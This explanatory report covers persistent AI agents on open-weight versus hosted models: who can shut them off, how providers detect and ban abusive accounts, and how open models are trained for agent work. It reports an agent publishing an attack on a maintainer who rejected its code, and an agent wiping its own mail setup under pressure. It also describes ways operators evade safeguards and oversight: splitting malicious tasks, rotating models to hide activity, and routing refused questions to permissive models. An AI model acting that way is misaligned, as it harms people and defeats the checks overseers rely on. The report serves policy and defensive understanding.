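# Open-weight models and AI agents that no provider can shut off

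## What an agent needs to keep running, and who can take it away

An AI agent is a trained model that runs in a loop with tools and works toward a goal over many steps. It may read a mailbox, edit files or run programs, and it uses each result in its next step. Many agents depend on a hosted model, which people use over the internet on servers that someone else controls. The company that runs those servers can stop the agent by closing the account or withdrawing the model. Other developers publish their models for download, and an agent that runs on a downloaded copy does not depend on such a company.

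People disagree about whether models should be released in a form that no provider can shut off. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, count private local use and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits of downloadable models, but argue that for the most capable models these benefits do not justify the developer's loss of control after release. How much control anyone loses depends on what an agent needs besides the model to keep running.

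### The parts of a persistent agent

Suppose a freelance programmer sets up an agent on the desktop computer in her office. Every hour it checks her email, answers what it can and fixes bugs her clients have reported. To keep doing this, it needs a model's weights, a way to run them, a harness, stored memory, hardware, credentials and money.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as files that do nothing on their own, but anyone with a copy can run the model. Inference is running a model to produce output, and an inference runtime is the program that loads the weights onto a machine and answers requests.

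A model by itself only produces output. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and a schedule, and carries out its actions. OpenClaw is an open-source harness that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging services, files and a command line. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw to run six agents in a live laboratory for two weeks in February 2026. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, a proprietary one.

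The harness also manages the agent's memory. In OpenClaw this is a folder of text files with standing instructions, long-term notes and daily logs, all of which the agent can rewrite. The model's weights do not change as the agent works, so whatever the programmer's agent has learned about her clients is stored in files like these. If she backs up the folder, she can use it with a different model.

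The harness and the model both need hardware, but they can run on separate machines. A harness runs on an ordinary computer or a cheap rented server. Shapira and colleagues gave each agent a rented virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, which stayed on around the clock. A capable model needs far more memory and processing power, so many people have someone else run the model.

Credentials are the passwords and keys that let the agent use outside services. They can be hard for an agent to get. The agents in the laboratory needed a lot of human help to open email accounts. An agent can also easily lose access by accident. A researcher there pressed one agent, Ash, to delete a confidential email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so it wiped its own mail set-up instead. The email stayed on the mail company's servers, but Ash could not read its mail until its owner reinstalled the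 software by hand.

An agent needs money to keep running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's running costs into inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. Today a human sponsor normally covers all of these.

### One turn of the agent loop

An agent's work comes in turns, and a scheduler can start one without any human message. In OpenClaw the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. For the programmer's agent, the ten o'clock turn goes like this:

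1. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the memory files, a description of each tool and the instruction to check the inbox.
2. It sends the prompt to the model's endpoint, the network address at which the model answers.
3. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool (here, one that lists unread email) and gives the arguments for it.
4. The harness checks the arguments, runs the tool with the owner's mail password and receives two messages, one of them a client's bug report.
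5. The harness adds this result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the endpoint. The model now returns a call to open the faulty file, then one to edit it, then one to run the tests. Each call is another round trip.
6. When the model returns an ordinary answer with no tool call, the turn ends. The harness saves the record and waits until eleven.

In steps 3 and 4, the model and the harness have strictly separate jobs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Every action needs a working endpoint to choose it and a working harness to carry it out, so anyone who can interrupt either one can stop the agent. Anthropic does run a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, however, and an owner who leaves Anthropic for another model has to replace them.

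An agent that can run on a schedule may still depend on people to start its work. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents, which used the models of early 2026, rarely set up scheduled tasks unless the owner told them to, and kept going back to asking for instructions. Most of what the agents did began with a human message.

### Moving the model onto the owner's machine

At first the programmer uses a proprietary model hosted by a company that keeps the weights private. The endpoint is an address at that company, and every request carries a key tied to her account. If the company closes the account, every later request fails and the agent can no longer do its work.

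She then downloads an open-weight model, starts an inference runtime on a machine in her office and changes the endpoint so that prompts go to that machine. OpenClaw's *Local models* shows that the software change takes only a few lines of configuration, with a new address, a model name and some limits. The memory folder, the mail password and the hourly schedule stay the same.

Hardware is the main expense. To run an agent comfortably, OpenClaw recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or equivalent graphics processors, a setup that costs roughly $30,000 or more. A single 24-gigabyte graphics card can handle only lighter prompts. The owner also loses a hosting company's safety filters, and OpenClaw warns that small or heavily compressed models are easier to manipulate through text that an attacker plants in, for example, an email.

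Many real set-ups combine local and hosted models. OpenClaw advises users who run a local model to keep hosted models configured as fallbacks, and it also explains how to use a hosted model first with a local one as the fallback. If the provider becomes unavailable, an agent with a local fallback may keep running on a weaker model. An owner who believes her agent is fully local may also find that it has been using a hosted model whenever the machine running the local one was down.

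### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

A common setup falls between the two versions of the programmer's agent. The agent uses an open-weight model through an inference host, a company that runs such models, its own or others', and sells access to them. The agent still depends on a provider, even though its model is open-weight.

Product names don't always show whether an agent's model runs on the user's machine or a provider's. Ollama is best known for software that runs models on a user's own computer, but the company also sells inference on its servers. OpenClaw's *Ollama* lists three supported set-ups: local models only, cloud models only, or both through the same program. One of OpenClaw's example configurations points to Ollama's servers and names a cloud version of Kimi K2.5. Although that model's weights are public, Ollama can refuse requests from an agent configured this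 way. Finding out which set-up an agent uses requires checking whose machine its endpoint leads to.

The table sets out who could stop the programmer's agent in each case. Her harness stays on the office desktop throughout.

| Who | Proprietary hosted model | Open-weight model at an inference host | Open-weight model on the owner's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Closes the account, limits requests or retires the model | Can act only if it is also the host | Has no switch |
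| The inference host | Often the developer itself | Closes the account or drops the model; the owner can take the same model elsewhere | There is none |
| The owner | Ends the harness process, deletes the key or unplugs the desktop | The same | The same, and can also stop the runtime |
| Email company, code-hosting site | Close their accounts, which ends that part of the work | The same | The same |
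| Internet supplier | Cuts the agent off from its model | The same | Cuts off email and clients; inference continues |
| Electricity supplier | Stops the harness | The same | Stops harness and model together |
| Police or a court | Seize the desktop, or order the owner or the provider to stop | The same | Seize the machines or order the owner to stop |

An agent has no model provider only if it runs an open-weight model on hardware its operator controls. An operator who uses an inference host still depends on a provider, but she can switch to another host that serves the same weights or download them herself. If the developer of a proprietary model withdraws it, its customers must change models.

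Rented hardware is a borderline case. If the programmer had put the weights on a server rented from a cloud company, no model provider would be involved, but the cloud company could still shut the server off, even without knowing that a model was running on it.

### Open weights, open source and revocation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. The term "open source" is stricter because it requires developers to release the essential components, which may include training data, source code and documentation, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. People still disagree about which components are essential. The Open Source Initiative, which approves software licences, drew up *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* partly because companies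 were calling restricted systems open source.

An agent runs just as well on a model whose training data only the developer has seen, but the difference between an open-weight model and a fully open one matters over the years. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search agents, points out that users of an open-weight model can go on using and training the version they have, but its developer may keep the next version proprietary. Users also can't rebuild the model from different data with the weights alone.

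Revocation is a provider's withdrawal of access to a model, for one account or for everyone. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts a model can also monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. It could stop distributing the files, which would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would still work.

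Once a model has been downloaded, the developer also has no central point from which to observe how people use or change it, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A developer who wanted to act against a harmful agent would often not know that it was running.

### What "no provider can shut it off" means

No provider can shut off an agent, in the sense used here, if a complete copy of the model's weights runs on hardware the agent's operator controls and the agent can work without sending model requests to another company's servers. A model provider can then revoke an account or the whole model without stopping inference. This definition covers only the model, not the other dependencies on the list.

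Other people can still stop the agent, most easily its owner. Qu and colleagues call termination trivial for an agent that runs on a sponsor's accounts and machines, because the sponsor can shut down the process or revoke its credentials. During the laboratory study, an owner who thought two agents had fallen into an endless exchange took one of them down, though a person had in fact been prompting them every few messages. Outside companies have cruder means of stopping an agent. If the mail company closes the programmer's account, her agent can no longer read bug reports, but it can still edit the code on her disk.

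In such a case, the owner stops an instance, which is one running copy of a model or agent on particular hardware. Unplugging her machine ends her instance but doesn't affect anyone else's copy of the same weights. When a provider retires a hosted model, every agent that depends on that service stops at once, except those that have a fallback.

An ownerless agent is a running agent that no person or organisation directs or answers for. An agent whose owner is unknown is easily mistaken for an ownerless one. In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed it. The operator later came forward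 anonymously.

In Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward*, the operator says the agent was an OpenClaw instance on a virtual machine. The operator reports switching it between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything it did, giving it very little guidance ("you respond, dont ask me") and letting it run for six days after the attack. Shambaugh could not appeal to the operator or the providers because he did not know who they were. If one provider had closed the operator's account, the agent would have lost only one of its several models.

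The law makes truly ownerless AI even rarer, at least on paper. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a hypothetical "Orphan AI" and concludes that the firm that programmed it remains responsible for what it does as a tool or as an agent. That responsibility weakens only if the AI can run its own company, which existing rules do not allow without legal persons to oversee it. But somebody who is liable in principle may have died, lost interest or never been identified.

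If the programmer died, her agent would keep checking her email under any of the three arrangements. With a hosted model, it would stop when her payment card expired or the provider closed the account. If the model ran in her office, there would be no inference bill, and the agent would run until the hardware failed or someone cut the power.

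## How hosted providers cut off abusive agents

A provider can close an abusive agent's account almost at once, but finding it can take weeks because the agent sends its requests through the same service as everyone else. Most of the public evidence on how providers find and close these accounts comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which host their own models and publish reports on accounts they have banned. The companies choose which cases to publish, and the reports can't include abuse they never noticed.

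### From a blocked request to a ban

A hosting provider receives everything an agent's harness sends to the model, including the memory files, and can check it before the model answers. Anthropic uses classifiers for this, which are smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and outputs during an interaction. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so an agent can lose one step of its work but keep its account.

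Some abuse is hard to see in a single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, they talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like an ordinary role-play set-up, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the developer split the work into small tasks over many sessions.

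To catch abuse like this, investigators need records of an account's activity over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company required 30-day retention of customer data for that model, partly to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Some customers have zero-data-retention arrangements, under which nobody stores their prompts and answers. One platform that resold access to Claude used such a service to hide what its customers were asking.

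Hosted providers can learn a lot about the people behind an account from its stored conversations and memory files. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of users who asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which explained how to build believable false personas and keep Facebook from noticing that the accounts worked together. Anthropic found a group aligned with an Iranian opposition movement running a shared agent platform whose memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. If that platform had run on downloaded weights, the files would have stayed on the group's own machines.

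A hosting provider sees only part of an abusive operation. Anthropic can watch someone prepare an influence operation, but it relies on outside research to learn what happened to the posts afterwards. Outsiders also start some investigations. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, led Anthropic to the account behind a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic.

Banning one account achieves little if its owner has others, so investigators try to identify which accounts are linked and who runs them. A hosting provider can compare email addresses, payment cards, network addresses and recurring instructions across all its customers. Anthropic found, for example, that two of three surveillance operations it had traced to Chinese local security bodies used the same commercial VPN exit point. Confidence in such conclusions varies. Anthropic had only low confidence that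 a contractor, rather than the Chinese security services, ran an operation to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

If an agent ran on its owner's copy of the weights, no model provider would have records like these. An investigator would have to start from whatever traces the agent left elsewhere, as Scott Shambaugh did after an agent attacked him in a blog post.

Anthropic bans the accounts it has linked to an operator and, in many cases, the organisation they belong to. It then writes new detection rules based on the operator's habits, so that a new account behaving the same way triggers an alert, and it uses what it has learned to improve its classifiers. If an account shows signs of resale, or of use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, the company can demand proof of identity and ban users who fail to provide it.

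Finally, providers share indicators of abuse, such as domain names, network addresses and the names of fake profiles, with other AI companies, social networks and governments. OpenAI told Anthropic about users who had returned to its platform after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing political tweets in batches of fifty. If the operator had been running a model at home, no provider could have acted on the tip, though the social network carrying the tweets still could have.

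### What the published cases count

The largest set of figures, on cyberattacks, comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The paper included only accounts with enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the total number of bans was higher. Four in five users in the sample had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

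Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds together the operator's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, users asked less often for help building malware and more often for help with work inside a network they had already entered, such as listing its user accounts.

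That is some evidence that attackers are giving AI more of the dangerous work, but Anthropic designed the score and selected the sample, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. An account can also score highly without any known victim, because the score measures how worrying the use was, not whether an attack succeeded. The analysis covers what users did with the model but doesn't give the time between an account's first misuse and its ban, which would best show how fast enforcement works.

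In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers built a framework around Claude Code and used it against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. A few of the attacks succeeded.

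Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying victims and working with the authorities. At its peak the framework was making several requests a second, so it could still do a great deal through any account that Anthropic had not yet found. The attackers had access for more than ten days, because they were already active before Anthropic detected them.

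The September 2026 report on misuse covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks and fraud to surveillance and weapons. Some used agents that ran unattended. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, ran thirteen scheduled agents to collect material from sources including US military and government websites. Across the cyber cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and the agents all had operators, though Anthropic could not always name them.

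OpenAI's 2026 reports describe individual operations and give few totals. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that combined human workers with automated chat. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, and it estimates that the scam was defrauding hundreds of victims a month. In June, OpenAI reported banning two more groups of accounts, both probably from China, that had produced posts about American data centres and tariffs. Neither campaign seems to have reached much of a real audience. OpenAI did not say how many accounts were in either group or how long they had been active.

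### Weeks of use on stolen keys

A program sends an API key with its requests to a hosted model, and anyone who copies that key can use the account behind it. To the provider, this looks like a legitimate customer sending more requests than usual. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing power at the victim's expense, and hide their activity behind the victim's account, because the provider's records attribute the requests to the victim.

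Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, took AI keys from several of the companies they broke into. One of them used a stolen key for roughly three weeks, during which the attacker compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing requests with those of the keys' owners. The campaign had 42 targets, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them. According to Anthropic, all the keys in these cases came from customers' systems, not its own.

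METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported one such theft from the victim's side. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a rented server, behind a login page. The server's web application, written largely by AI, had a fault that silently switched the login off and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models.

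METR eventually noticed the theft itself and told the AI company. It had not noticed sooner partly because its evaluations regularly use huge amounts of computing and produce odd error messages, so a surge in both did not stand out. Its internal dashboard also did not show everyone the requests that had hit the provider's limits. The AI company had granted the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and that kind of key did not allow a spending limit. Once METR understood what was happening, it revoked the researcher's access, stopped the server and replaced every credential on it.

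An ordinary customer who pays by card would probably have noticed much sooner. But the delay was about three weeks in both the METR and ShinyHunters cases, and longer in the hacktivist's. Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay, but they show that an agent using a stolen key can run for weeks even when the provider has the technical means to stop it.

Some thieves now target AI access itself. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who stole several providers' keys from an AI vendor's testing system, switched to them automatically, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to reach it failed. In May 2026, METR faced attackers who probably wanted money and may also have wanted access to the most advanced models. They used agents heavily to search for weaknesses,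 but METR found no sign that they had obtained any private data.

### Resellers and replacement accounts

When someone buys access through a reseller, the provider knows only the reseller's account. One platform let life scientists use Claude in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Its customers included virologists with links to military institutions. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and Anthropic discovered the platform while investigating that request.

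Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and informed other AI companies and the authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through other companies with zero-data-retention arrangements. Anthropic was still banning accounts connected to the group when it published the case. This is the best-documented return after a ban in the September report, and it shows that a ban may delay a determined operator only briefly.

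Other operators hold spare accounts from the start. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated news in Bengali. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. These figures come only from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba. The case involves copying a model's abilities rather than an abusive agent, but it gives an idea of how many replacement accounts a wealthy organisation can get.

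For this reason, Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together. Identity checks also make each new account harder to open, but criminals can get past them. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies also ran a system that got fake accounts past identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces.

### Operators who use several models

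An operator who loses access to one model may already be using another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that more and more of the groups OpenAI banned appeared to be using several AI models. One of them, an influence operation that was probably Russian, had come back after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators.

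The chikungunya platform did something similar automatically. Its developer changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. One of the developer's tests failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

A model's refusal may also fail to stop an operation. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI knew about the local models only because the user kept returning to ChatGPT for help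 with the reports.

Safeguards on strong models can still limit misuse when the alternatives are less capable. Anthropic followed a researcher outside the United States who spent several weeks planning experiments to adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on two of the company's weakest models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, but the estimate fits what it knew about the two models' limited skill in biology. The safeguards would help less if the researcher could find a model elsewhere that was as strong as the blocked ones but had weaker safeguards.

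### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Account bans remove one customer at a time. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models from everyone.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic said that day that the directive ordered it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official as saying that the letter came from the Commerce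 Department.

According to Anthropic, the directive covered only foreign nationals. Because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. Bloomberg Government reported that both models were off by the next day. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

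The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic objected that the findings were minor and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of advanced models.

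Anthropic also tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which is from the same family as the open-weight model that ran most of the agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, other models still had the ability that had worried the government after the suspension.

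On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic was still discussing wider access to Mythos 5 with the government that day. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Users had had it for three days before losing access for almost 19 days. The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to restore it as soon as possible.

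CyberScoop reported that Fable 5's return followed weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department. The model came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic could change the safeguards for all users at once because they all reached the model through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners.

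A suspension like this would have been an inconvenience for the freelance programmer. If her agent had been using Fable 5, its requests would have failed from the evening of 12 June until she or a fallback setting switched it to Opus 4.8.

A later order might affect fewer people if providers could check users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether they should have controls for this. With such controls, Anthropic could have cut off only foreign users, but it would also have had to collect more information about every customer.

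### What a ban leaves in place

A ban reliably ends one account's use of one provider's model, which stops an agent with no fallback the next time it calls the model. Banning a stolen key also takes away computing power that the thief was using without paying. In the published cases, the operators who returned used a new account, another person's key, a reseller or a different model.

A provider has no similar control over the rest of the agent. The group with the thirteen scheduled agents saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so each new session could continue an attack where the last one had stopped. Anthropic closed the accounts, but closing an account does not delete files on the operator's own machines. Any other model able to follow those instructions could take over the work. By the time Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that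 had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline, without Claude.

Banning an account does not stop a system that already runs on its operator's own machines, and the clearest example is a case from Mali. A consultant in Bamako used Claude to design and program a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three national mobile networks and can write a dossier on the user of any phone number, without requiring a court order. The language model that writes the dossiers runs on the platform's own machines. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but acknowledges that the ban had no effect on the platform already in use.

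## Open-weight models trained to act as agents since 2025

An operator who loses access to a hosted model can continue with a downloaded one only if the downloaded model can do the same work. Since mid-2025, developers have trained open-weight models specifically to act as agents.

### How a model learns to use tools

A harness is an ordinary program, so it can carry out a tool call only if the model writes the call in a format the program can read. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, describes the format Kimi K2 uses. The model writes each call between special markers and numbers the calls in order. The harness labels each result with the number of its call, so the model can make several calls at once and tell the results apart.

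Kimi K2 sometimes formats tool calls incorrectly. Moonshot therefore built an "enforcer", which detects when the model begins a tool call and then allows only text that fits the template. The enforcer is separate from the weights, so people who download the model will get an occasional broken call unless their runtime has a similar feature.

The model also has to learn when to call a tool and what to do with the answer. Developers teach this with demonstrations, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as sequences of tool calls, observations and decisions. One demonstration might show an agent looking up a customer's order, getting an error, correcting the order number and then issuing a refund. The internet has few records like this, and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) calls such data inherently scarce. Developers therefore make most of it themselves.

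Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with written criteria for success. Language models simulated the users, while a separate program simulated the tools, tracked the effects of earlier calls and sometimes returned a failure. Another model judged each attempt, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for training. Simulated results were not accurate enough for programming tasks, so agents ran real code for those tasks in isolated environments called sandboxes.

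After learning to imitate these demonstrations, the model goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts many tasks, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. This is easiest when a program can check the result. Moonshot turned bug reports and proposed code changes from GitHub into tasks with tests that the finished code had to pass. Its system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

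For each task, Kimi K2 makes several attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the attempts:

(r − r̄ − τ · log(π_new / π_old))²

Here r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward for all attempts at that task. The ratio π_new / π_old is the adjusted model's probability of producing the attempt divided by the previous version's. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The quantity shrinks when the model becomes more likely to produce the successes and less likely to produce the failures. A larger value of the constant τ keeps the adjusted model closer to the previous version.

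Rewards can also discourage waste. Moonshot penalised answers that exceeded a length limit. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a separate family of open-source models, lists a penalty for tool calls. In training for tool use and search, the penalty applied only to attempts that got the right answer. This presumably taught the model to avoid unnecessary calls without discouraging it from trying hard problems.

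Later developers trained their models on a wider range of work. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on scenarios in conversation, coding and office work. Its developers trained twelve specialist models, then used them as teachers for a single model. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 on a test of Korean office work, compared with 3.4 for its predecessor. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields.

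Anyone who downloads one of these models gets the trained weights but not the training data. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) looked at the technical reports of five leading model families, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2. All five relied mainly on synthetic data for agent training, and none of the developers had released the data or described in detail how they made it.

### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

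*Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), dates Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), to July 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss followed in August. Alibaba's Qwen family added Qwen3-Coder, a model for coding agents, in 2025 and reached Qwen3.6 in 2026.

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 32 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. It therefore needs less computation to run, but it takes up just as much space because all its weights must stay available. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is far smaller, with roughly 120 billion parameters.

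Moonshot tested Kimi K2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects. The model solved 65.8% on the first attempt, compared with 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later ran the same benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version, scored 56.2%, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 54.8% and gpt-oss scored 42.6%. Among hosted models, GPT-5 scored 63.0% and Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7%. Moonshot's report had listed Opus 4 at 72.5%, a figure from its developer, so a gap of several points between scores from different testers may not reflect a difference between the models.

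The 2026 models are larger. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, has 1.6 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. Moonshot trained the model to work at about four bits per parameter and stores the weights at that precision, but they still take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly sixty times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

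Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive. Moonshot could sue a company for breaking the licence if it learned of the breach. Training materials remain closed even when the licence is permissive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

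Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic work at a command line. The hosted Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Until then, the company could still have withdrawn the model from everyone. American companies are also releasing large agent models, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

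### How far open models trail hosted ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the delay in days. He counts from the day a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as the open-weight model on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. By this measure Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

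Ergo had caught up with the hosted model Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on a general index. Anyone with enough hardware could download K3.1 Pro less than five months after the US government had Fable 5 taken away from its users. The higher score doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro equals Fable 5 at the security work that had worried the government.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

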